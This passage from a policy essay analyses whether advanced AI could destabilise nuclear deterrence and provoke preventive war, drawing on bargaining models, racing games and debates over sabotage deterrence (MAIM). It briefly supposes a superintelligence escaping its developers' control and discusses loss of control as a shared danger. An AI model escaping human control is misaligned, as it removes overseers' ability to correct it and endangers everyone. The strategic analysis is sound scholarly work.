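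However, the warheads' chances of surviving may not be independent, which can help the attacker. China's submarines carry 12 warheads each, so sinking one destroys all 12. If all 600 warheads were in groups of 12 that survived or were destroyed together, and each group had a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving, the risk of any retaliation would be about 5 percent, compared with 45 percent if the chances were independent. If one cyberattack could disable the whole force, the risk might be as low as 1 in 1,000.

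With the same 1 in 1,000 average, the chance of at least one hit could also rise from 45 percent to as much as 60 percent if firing interceptors at one group of warheads left fewer for another. Stopping the first group would then make the second more likely to get through.

A hidden flaw in the attacker's plan would be worse. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all its interceptors share a software fault that lets one warhead in ten through. The risk of at least one hit rises only from 45 to 48 percent, but if the fault exists, about 60 warheads arrive. The attacker could not rule out such a fault by rehearsing, because it cannot practise on its rival's real submarines and command networks. Fearon considers this a strong reason to doubt that any AI could give a leader confidence in a first strike.

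### What depends on unknown technology

The most secure claims on Fearon's side rest on known physics and logistics. Seawater will still block radar, a missile will still arrive within about half an hour, and a defender will always be able to make some choices at random. Manufacturing and testing will take time, although nobody knows how much AI and robots could shorten it. These facts make a disarming strike harder but do not rule it out. For example, radar satellites might still find a submarine by its wake on the surface.

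The claims that superintelligence could make the oceans transparent, disable a command network without warning or make interceptors a hundred times cheaper all depend on technology that nobody has. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy could protect against it. He admits he does not know what a state could do about an AI that could control its leaders' minds. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who ask whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

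Between these extremes, much depends on how long the follower has to respond. Netting and decoys are cheap, but a new class of submarine takes a decade at today's pace. Lalwani accepts that very fast AI progress could change her conclusions about deterrence. If military technology kept improving at its present rate, a leader six months ahead probably could not disarm China or Russia. If AI compressed decades of weapons research and production into those six months, the existing evidence about submarines and missile defence would be of little use in predicting the outcome.

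A government might also act on a false belief that it could win. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI that claimed to be completely certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A cautious president would not, but one who expected the advantage to disappear within months might take the risk. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A rival that wrongly feared a disarming strike might attack first.

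Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Rendall and colleagues also warn that unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to launch their own weapons. The danger could begin long before anyone had the weapons. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrents to build more warheads and to rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. Such a state would be harder to disarm, but a false alarm would be more likely to start a nuclear war.

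## Why an expected shift in power can lead to war

Fearon's doubts about a first strike build on his earlier work. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight at all. War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the outcome that fighting would bring.

In his example, two people must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits exist even when one side is much stronger. Someone with a 90 percent chance of winning should hold out for at least $70, but the weaker person would rather give up the whole $100 than pay $20 for a 10 percent chance. A bitter dispute or a strong army therefore does not explain a war by itself,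 because something must also stop the two sides from finding a deal or trusting it.

### What each side hides

One obstacle is private information. If both people in the example are sure they would win, each will refuse anything less than $80, and no split can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that rational rivals with the same information would not disagree like this, so at least one must know something the other does not. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan had studied Russia's forces closely and had a good plan for beating them. But it could not persuade the Russians of this, because they would not have believed a claim without details, and explaining the plan would have ruined it.

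Cyberweapons would create the same difficulty. A government able to disable its rival's command network could prove that ability only by revealing the flaw it would exploit, which the rival would then repair. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information leaves too much about war unexplained. In the standard models, a government that knew exactly what would satisfy its rival would concede it, however much it was. But Britain grew more certain of what Hitler wanted, and went to war with Germany in 1939 because it was unwilling to grant it. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could likewise give a government a new reason to fight.

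### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other main explanation is the *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because a party that grows stronger cannot bind itself to keep the terms. He uses this to explain preventive war, which a state begins now because it expects to be weaker later. The rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it has good reason to promise its rival generous terms. But once it is stronger it can demand better terms for itself, and there is no world government to make it keep its promise.

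According to Fearon, a declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" later, so it may go to war even if it does not expect an invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. A Russian promise of restraint would have been pointless because it was obvious that no one could enforce it. The problem remains even when both sides understand each other perfectly and dislike war.

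Powell describes the general case. Two states divide benefits that arrive period after period, and either can fight to lock in the share it would expect to win. Bargaining breaks down when one side's strength grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by staying at peace. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of the benefits for good, and both states care about the future nearly as much as the present. If Δ is the change in the chance of winning, a sufficient condition for war is

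Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, an expected shift in power of more than 25 percentage points is enough to lead to war. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

Fearon shows that the same mechanism can explain surprise attacks. A state that keeps talking instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is a shift in power. When war destroys a fifth of the benefits, no peace is stable if striking first instead of second improves a state's chances of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it mostly makes other disputes harder to settle.

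Powell's mechanism also covers disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights, which overlook northern Israel. Taiwan may be another case. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips are made there, so a state that conceded Taiwan might have weaker AI, and less bargaining power, in the next dispute.

### How large a fall is enough

A simple model shows when a declining state would attack even if its rival offered everything it could. Suppose the two states dispute something worth 1 in each period, such as territory or influence, and the winner of a war keeps all of it for good. Weight the periods so that holding it forever is also worth 1, and let δ be the share of that total that lies in the future. If δ is 0.9, the present period counts for a tenth of the total and all later periods for nine-tenths.

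The declining state would win a war today with probability p. Its losses from fighting would be c on the same scale, so attacking now is worth p − c.

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it today is everything, which is worth 1 − δ. By the next period its chance of winning has fallen by Δ, and a war would be worth only p − Δ − c. The rival, now stronger, has no reason to offer more than that, and offers nothing if the figure is below zero. The future is therefore worth δ·max(0, p − Δ − c), and the declining state attacks when

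p − c > (1 − δ) + δ·max(0, p − Δ − c)

If δ = 0.9, p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, attacking is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the state's strength will not fall, peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73, so it stays at peace. Each percentage point drop in its chance of winning lowers the value of peace by 0.009, so it attacks if it expects a drop of more than about 3.3 points. For example, it would attack if it expected its chance of winning to fall from 90 to 86 percent.

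If c is 0.85, as it might be when nuclear retaliation is likely, attacking is worth only 0.05. Having everything for one period is worth more, at 0.1, so no fall in strength is large enough to justify war.

The result depends heavily on how soon the shift arrives. "Today" means the time before the shift, and the shorter that time is, the less a generous offer today can make up for what comes after. If today counted for half of the total, the less damaging war would be worth fighting only to avoid a fall in p of more than 0.3, instead of 0.033. If today counted for only a hundredth, even the more damaging war would be worth fighting to avoid a fall of 0.01. An intelligence explosion that changed the military balance within months would be close to that case. The size and speed of the shift stop mattering only when c is greater than p, because war is then worse than losing everything in dispute.

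Fearon also points out that in his model, the destruction from a war is weighed against the stakes, so the same destruction counts for less when a government has more to gain or lose. A government that thinks superintelligence will decide whether it survives will accept a war that it would not fight over a border.

The threshold of 0.033 is low partly because the rising state is assumed to take everything that the two save by not fighting. If war would cost each side 0.2 and they later split the saving evenly, the threshold would be about 0.23. If the declining state kept the whole saving, it would be about 0.43. A rising state that could somehow guarantee its rival a good share of the saving would be much safer from attack.

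### Which side is tempted to strike

What follows is an inference from Fearon and Powell's reasoning, which was not about superintelligence. The condition applies to whichever state expects to become weaker, and which state that is depends on whether the leader's advantage will last.

If both governments expect the lead to grow, the follower is the declining state. It is tempted to strike early, while the leader would rather wait. The *LessWrong* post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes a similar argument, claiming that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, also gives the rival a reason to attack a state racing towards it.

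The follower's temptation to attack does not last, however. With δ at 0.9 and c at 0.2, a follower with an even chance of winning would attack to avoid a fall of about 8 points in that chance, and one with a 40 percent chance would attack to avoid a fall of about 9. At 30 percent it would not attack, because war would be worth no more than a single period of having everything. The danger from a follower is therefore greatest while the two sides are still close. Once it is far behind, it has little to gain from fighting, even if it expects to fall further.

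If both states expect the lead to fade, the leader is the declining state. It is tempted to use its advantage before its rival catches up, while the follower gains by waiting, avoiding provocation and making concessions that it can later reverse. The leader's chances of winning a war start high, so even a small fall in them can tempt it to attack if war would do it little harm. Similarly, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) argues that war is unlikely, but that states are more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

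The temptation to attack could also pass from one state to the other. If AI improved explosively and then ran into physical limits, the follower would have the most reason to attack before the rapid improvement began, and the leader would have the most reason to attack as it approached those limits.

Governments may not agree about which future is coming:

| Leader expects its lead to | Follower expects the lead to | Who is tempted to strike |
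|---|---|---|
| Grow | Grow | The follower |
| Fade | Fade | The leader |
| Fade | Grow | Both |
| Grow | Fade | Neither |

The third row shows the most dangerous case. Suppose both governments agree that the leader would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but each expects its own chances to drop by 10 percentage points. With δ at 0.9 and c at 0.2, the leader values war at 0.4 and peace at no more than 0.37. The follower values war at 0.2 and peace at no more than 0.19. Both would rather fight now, even though they agree on the present balance of power.

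In the fourth row, each government is confident about its own future and both prefer to wait. Which row applies may depend on whether governments think more about their own unreleased models, which tends to make them hopeful, or about what their rivals may be hiding, which tends to make them afraid. Military planners usually prepare for the worst case, which makes the third row more likely.

In every row, the incentive to fight depends on the chance of winning a war and the losses it would cause. The gap in AI matters only if it changes one of these, so a follower whose nuclear weapons stayed secure would have no reason to strike early, and the leader would have no temporary advantage to exploit.

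### When the rival's programme is hidden

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides see the shift coming. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If a rival could see the investment, it would threaten to attack, and the threat would be enough to prevent the investment. A state that can hide its programme may be tempted to finish it in secret and then present its rival with the result. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

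Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study a rival whose programme is known but whose progress is not. In their model, one state has a new weapon, and the other has some chance of acquiring it in each period. The first state is more likely to attack if the shift would be large, likely and lasting. Their model also lets the declining state keep the savings from peace once the shift has happened. With δ = 0.9, a 90 percent chance of winning today and costs of 0.2 on each side, their formula gives these results:

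- If the rival's success would cut the first state's chance of winning by 50 points, it attacks when success in the next period has a probability above one-third.
- If the cut would be 80 points, a probability above one-twelfth is enough.

When the rival's chance of success rises over time, the first state may put off war and its costs until success looks close. A rival that hides its progress can therefore reduce the danger of war, since the first state never sees that success is certain. The rival may also get lucky and finish early, as the Soviet Union did with its atomic bomb in 1949.

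Secrecy thus raises the risk of war in one model and lowers it in the other. The United States and China each know that the other is developing advanced AI, so their position mostly resembles the one Bas and Coe describe. A suspected secret government project, far ahead of anything public, would be closer to Debs and Monteiro's. AI also has no equivalent of the first bomb test. If capability rises in small steps, there may be no clear sign of when a rival becomes too dangerous to attack, and a leader that keeps postponing an attack may find that it has waited too long.

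Bas and Coe illustrate the danger of a fading lead with the Musket Wars in New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, northern Maori tribes got muskets from European traders and could expect other tribes to get them soon. They attacked tribes that had none. The wars lasted almost 30 years and by some estimates reduced the native population by more than a quarter. Bas and Coe conclude that the attackers wanted to use their advantage before it disappeared. That is plausible, but muskets also made raiding easier and safer, and tribes with old rivalries might have attacked even if they had expected to remain the only ones with muskets.

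War can also come before either side has the weapon, if both foresee it and expect it to favour one of them. Bas and Coe apply this to the Six-Day War of 1967, drawing on disputed research that treats Israel's nuclear programme as a major cause. They expect such wars to be rare, because governments seldom know what the next important weapon will be or how much it will matter. Superintelligence is unusual because people have discussed it for years before anyone could build it. But its military effects are so uncertain that, on Bas and Coe's reasoning, many governments would wait rather than attack. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. They think the risk would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

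### Why such wars are rarer than the theory suggests

Power shifts all the time, and most shifts do not lead to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he looked only at wars, so he could not show how often states had declined without going to war. Fearon accepts the political scientist Jack Levy's judgement that preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves. In 1914 such motives made Germany more willing to risk war, but German leaders still seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

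*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tested statistically whether expected shifts in power lead to war. It used a forecast of each state's future strength, because leaders' expectations matter more than the power they can already see. The stronger a state was likely to become, the more likely its rival was to start a war against it. This supports the theory that an expected shift in power makes war more likely, but the probability of war can still be low even after it increases.

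In *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, Lee (2006) examined twelve power shifts between great powers from 1860 to 1945. He argues that war is likely if the declining state plans to win by rapid manoeuvre, and that the shift passes peacefully if it expects a war of attrition. In the terms used above, a quick victory means a low c. An AI that seemed to offer a quick victory with small losses would therefore be more dangerous than one that only made its owner stronger in a long war.

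*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war but that no democracy had ever started one. That record is less reassuring after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, counts as a preventive war because its aim was to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons.

A declining state also has options other than accepting its decline or going to war. In *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state that is unsure of its rival's aims can contain the rival in limited ways. A hostile rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so cooperation is better evidence of good intentions, and the declining state can stay at peace even during a large shift in power. Limited containment does not help if both states already know their aims conflict.

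The rising state can also give up some of its future strength. Fearon notes that in the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. Chadefaux shows in a model that shifts in power never cause war if states can bargain over the sources of their power, so any war must come from obstacles to such a bargain. With AI, the sources would include chips, data centres and model weights. Unlike territory, weights can be shared without the leader losing its own copy, but its rival could not easily check whether it was keeping back a better model. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might even let states make binding commitments. Binding commitments would remove the cause of the problem, but the most dangerous period might come before anyone trusted AI to provide them.

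A different criticism is that leaders seldom calculate this way. If they did, they should sometimes conclude from a rival's refusal to back down that it is stronger than they thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of how willing a rival was to fight. Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that leaders and their advisers often overestimate how precise their information is, especially when they leave diplomats out of the assessment or when the leader has no combat experience. This false certainty can make war more likely.

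Whether a state meets the condition for attack can depend on whether its chance of winning will fall by two percentage points or by four. No intelligence service could estimate the change that precisely, least of all for weapons that nobody has built. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what a particular leader would do. It is more useful for identifying dangerous beliefs: that the odds are about to get worse, that the change will come too fast for concessions to make up for it, and that a war fought now would bring few losses.

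## What a state that is falling behind can do

A follower that expects to fall further behind has alternatives to starting a war. It can wait and copy the leader, race harder, sabotage the leader's AI project, threaten to sabotage it, or bargain for a slower pace. Each option makes sense only if the follower holds certain beliefs about catching up.

| Option | What the follower has to believe |
|---|---|
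| Wait and copy | The gap will close, or the follower will reach a level that protects it before the leader can use its advantage |
| Race harder | Extra effort could put it ahead or keep it close |
| Attack or sabotage | It cannot catch up in time, and an attack would delay the leader long enough to matter |
| Threaten sabotage | It cannot catch up in time, and the leader would rather slow down than risk an attack |
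| Bargain | The leader also has something to fear from going on, and each side could check on the other |

### Waiting and copying

Waiting is the least demanding option and provokes nobody. As Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, if China expected to reach ASI soon after the United States, it would have no need to attack, because the United States would never get far enough ahead to dominate it. That expectation is reasonable if progress is fairly slow, or if China can keep stealing model weights well into an intelligence explosion and has enough chips to use them.

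RAND suggests that a state that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead in the longer competition if it is even modestly better at managing risks and recovering from accidents. This advantage would matter most if AI failures spread through infrastructure and supply chains, because a leader that had adopted unreliable AI everywhere would suffer most.

A government that waits to see whether the gap will close may lose its other options before it finds out. War may no longer be worthwhile if the follower's chance of winning falls. In the previous section's example, a follower with an even chance could gain by fighting, but one with a 30 percent chance could not. Sabotage may also stop working once the leader's AI is good enough to protect the project.

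### How the value of winning drives racing

A state that is behind can speed up instead of waiting. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, models when a state benefits from doing so. Two states each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating, which means spending less on reducing risks. One of them is certain to get AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B, the benefit of using AGI that somebody else developed. If either state accelerates, both lose c, for the shared dangers of AGI developed in a hurry. When both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A state that holds back while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

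Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a state (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs it c. Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, so the gain is 18. The expected payoffs then depend on c as follows:

| Choices | If c = 10 | If c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 70 each | 70 each |
| One accelerates | 78 for that state, 42 for the other | 58 for that state, 22 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 60 each | 40 each |

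When c is 10, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does, so both end up with 60 when they could have had 70. When c is 30, they are in a coordination game. Neither wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to, so they can avoid a race if each trusts the other not to accelerate.

Catch-up affects the term A − B. If the state that came second could soon use or copy nearly everything the winner had, B might be 80. The gain from accelerating would then fall to 6, and restraint would be stable even with c at 10. Governments that expect a lasting lead have more reason to race, whether or not they are right.

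In this model a state should always accelerate if its rival does, because the model assumes the rival has already caused the full harm. That assumption is questionable, and Abraham and colleagues list it among the things that future work could change. If a second racer added further harm, a state would do better to hold back whenever that harm exceeded (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 18 in the example.

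They also consider states that earn something from their AI each year until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given year, and r the extra income a state earns that year by accelerating alone. If each state sticks to one strategy throughout, restraint is stable when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B) + r·p/(1 − p)

Suppose c is 10 and accelerating lowers yearly income by 1, perhaps because rushed products fail. With a 10 percent chance of AGI each year, the right-hand side is 9 and restraint holds. With a 20 percent chance, it is 14 and restraint fails. An agreement that works while AGI is distant could therefore fail as AGI gets closer. But if accelerating raises yearly income, as better products usually do, restraint is harder to sustain when the wait for AGI is long.

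States that can respond to each other's choices can also keep the peace by each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This works only if they can detect cheating. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repeated play. In his first model, the two states sabotage each other even though mutual cooperation would bring the fastest economic growth. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, and so does adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

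### Why the state behind is more tempted to cut corners

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower, whereas the two states in Abraham and colleagues' model start level. Each state can race towards superintelligence or pause. If the superintelligence stays under control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the "winner's advantage". When W is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of the superintelligence, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. The chance of this is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

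Let P be the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the follower should pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))P − 1

Here σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. The leader's condition is the same except that 1 − P replaces P. Because P is more than half, the follower will probably lose if both pause, so it must fear losing control more than the leader does before it will pause. If σ is 0.1 and the leader would win 73 percent of the time if both paused, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 percent by racing while the leader pauses.

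The next table gives the values of C that lead to each outcome in a winner-take-all contest. These values follow from the conditions above and the matching ones for a state whose rival is racing.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
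| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A state with a large lead can stop first, because it can lose some of its advantage and still be ahead. But a desperate follower can then keep racing alone. If the loser ended up with half of what the winner gained, two evenly matched states could agree to pause once C reached about 0.3, instead of 1.6. Believing that catch-up is possible would have much the same effect as being more afraid of losing control.

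Roussel and colleagues think that the fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite polls, open letters from researchers and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in 2023. These show that people are worried, but a government can sign a declaration and still be unwilling to give up a chance at supremacy.

The model also makes pausing look easier than it would be. When both states pause, one still wins, with no risk, so a "pause" here is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. The jump from 27 to 62 percent overstates the follower's gain from skipping safety tests, which would be much smaller for a state short of chips. The game also ends when one state builds superintelligence, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own, which would change both states' choices and the risk of losing control.

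### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* examines proposals for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It grants their two main assumptions: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. The same assumptions imply that a rival will see the programme as a threat to its existence. The rival may try to keep up by stealing the research, and if security is poor, the United States would lose its lead. If security is too good for that, the rival has a reason to attack before the programme is finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited.

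The racing state could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close the programme was, or thought they could win. None of these possibilities should reassure it much. Rivals who do not understand the stakes are not racing, so there is less reason to race against them. A programme that needs enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Rivals who think they can win must be close behind, so nobody has time to spare for safety.

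Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for the same kind of coordination game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even quite poor verification could be enough. The result depends on valuing a lone victory at only 2, a figure reduced by the risks of war, of losing control and of a domestic dictatorship. A government that dismissed those risks might value it at 12, and would then race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

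The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is strongest against people who want to race because they expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage. Someone who wants only a general lead in technology can reject that assumption, and the paper accepts that a state can pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

### Attacking the leader's project

A state that is behind has the strongest reason to attack if it can neither catch up with the leader nor copy its models. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give the example of Russia, which has a weak AI industry and might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. China has a better chance of keeping up, so it has more to lose by attacking.

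An attack also has to give the follower time to catch up. A six-month delay would erase a six-month lead, but only if the follower kept working. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. If China stopped its own work to avoid this, it would still be six months behind when the delay ended.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, going to war over something as apparently harmless as a rival's AI research. But they add that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

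In a study for RAND, Burdette and Demelash drew up a framework of variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They asked how states would behave if rapid progress towards AGI continued, and deliberately left the technical forecasts aside. They found that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a follower attacking early would be acting on a forecast, while a state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose and might have weapons that made war less damaging to it.

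According to the newsletter Import AI's summary of a later version of the study, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because leaders who understand what superintelligence could do may prepare for it better but may also see more reason to attack.

### Threatening sabotage

A state that is falling behind might slow the leader just by threatening to disable its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states could deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that alone controlled a superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, and so would a superintelligence that escaped its control. Rivals therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this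 gains little by seeking dominance, so it should prefer to move more slowly and let others see what it is doing.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, rivals instead act before the leader gains its advantage, and the threat can deter even if the leader would never learn who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja say the aim is to delay a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. They want governments to tell one another what they would not tolerate, to escalate in steps, and eventually to verify one another's projects.

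Delaney breaks the prediction into three parts and gives a probability for each:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. Even at 80 percent each, the result would be only 51 percent. The estimates are Delaney's own judgement, but they show that several things have to go right for a threat of sabotage to restrain anyone.

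### Objections to MAIM

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was among the main critiques. Mazarr restates its case in a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts the threat is credible because, he argues, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects are concentrated and poorly secured, so a rival could disrupt them without destroying everything.

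Unlike a nuclear attack, AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step clearly justifies sabotage. Delaney points out that a leader could exploit this by expanding gradually, so that its rival never had an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design the next generation without people. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. That is weak evidence that the threat worked, because rivals may have had other reasons not to attack. It is also hard to tell from outside when a state has crossed the proposed line, since even METR struggled to judge Anthropic's progress from inside the company.

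Even a clear line might leave rivals too little time to act after it is crossed. Hendrycks and Khoja cite another critic, David Abecassis, as arguing that autonomous research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that in most projections it takes months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to draw the line earlier, when the danger is less obvious and an attack is harder to justify.

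AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that poor intelligence could cause a state to miss a real breakthrough, or to mistake normal work for a threat and attack without cause. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is close to dominance this year. If it is, intelligence agencies have an 80 percent chance of noticing; if it is not, they have a 10 percent chance of raising a false alarm. Only about 30 percent of alarms would then be correct.

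Hendrycks and Khoja accept the problem but say any race to superintelligence would have it, with or without their proposal. They are right that states would spy on each other and worry anyway, but a government that has promised to act on such warnings is under more pressure to do so. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The leader could also protect its computers or spread them over many sites. Delaney accepts that this might let American research survive an attack, but notes that it would cost money and take time, during which China could catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a leader that protected its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Mazarr objects that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then block the attack, so the threat would fail when it was most needed.

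Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable so that nobody can make a secret bid for dominance, but Mazarr wants them to be hard to destroy so that nobody gains by striking first. He compares this to the Cold War, when each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Which approach is better depends largely on whether an overwhelming advantage is possible. If it is, a leader with a well-protected project could go on to dominate its rivals. If progress is as gradual and uneven as Mazarr expects, vulnerable projects mostly create opportunities for war.

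Rehman and colleagues also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined state, because a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it destroyed. If it has any chance of escaping sabotage, it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and could push it towards safer methods. The threat would stop a project altogether only if the leader stood to lose more than the project itself, or if it got something in return for stopping, such as an equal halt by its rival.

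### Bargaining for a slower pace

Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for an American slowdown. This offer is most valuable to the leader when the follower is close behind. A leader far ahead has little to gain from stopping a distant rival, though it may still want to stop its own work for fear of losing control of its AI.

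Each side would have to know that the other was complying. *The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Katzke and Futerman, draws on research by Coe and Vaynman into why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its promises, but what they see may also help its enemies. Agreements work best when the military technology is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman thought a superintelligence project would come closer to meeting them, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on it. They conceded that more efficient algorithms could change this, and the computing needed for a given capability has kept falling since.

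Researchers also disagree about whether such a treaty would need to be backed by force. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it mostly would not, since a state that understood the dangers would want to build superintelligence only if it thought others were doing so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that allows "Protective Actions" against a state that builds superintelligence anyway, including narrowly targeted airstrikes once diplomacy has failed. The paper predicts that some governments will wrongly believe the technology would benefit them. If even one capable state believes this, shared fear will not be enough to sustain the agreement.

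### Whether China acts as if it were in such a race

China's present behaviour fits waiting and copying better than a desperate race. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official thinking, Chinese experts do not expect to be at a profound strategic disadvantage soon. They expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be concentrating on adoption, while the United States concentrates on frontier models. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

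The open-weight models support the same conclusion, but only weakly. A government convinced that the first state to build superintelligence would rule the others would probably not let its companies give away some of their best work. But the companies have commercial reasons to do this, since free models win users from American rivals.

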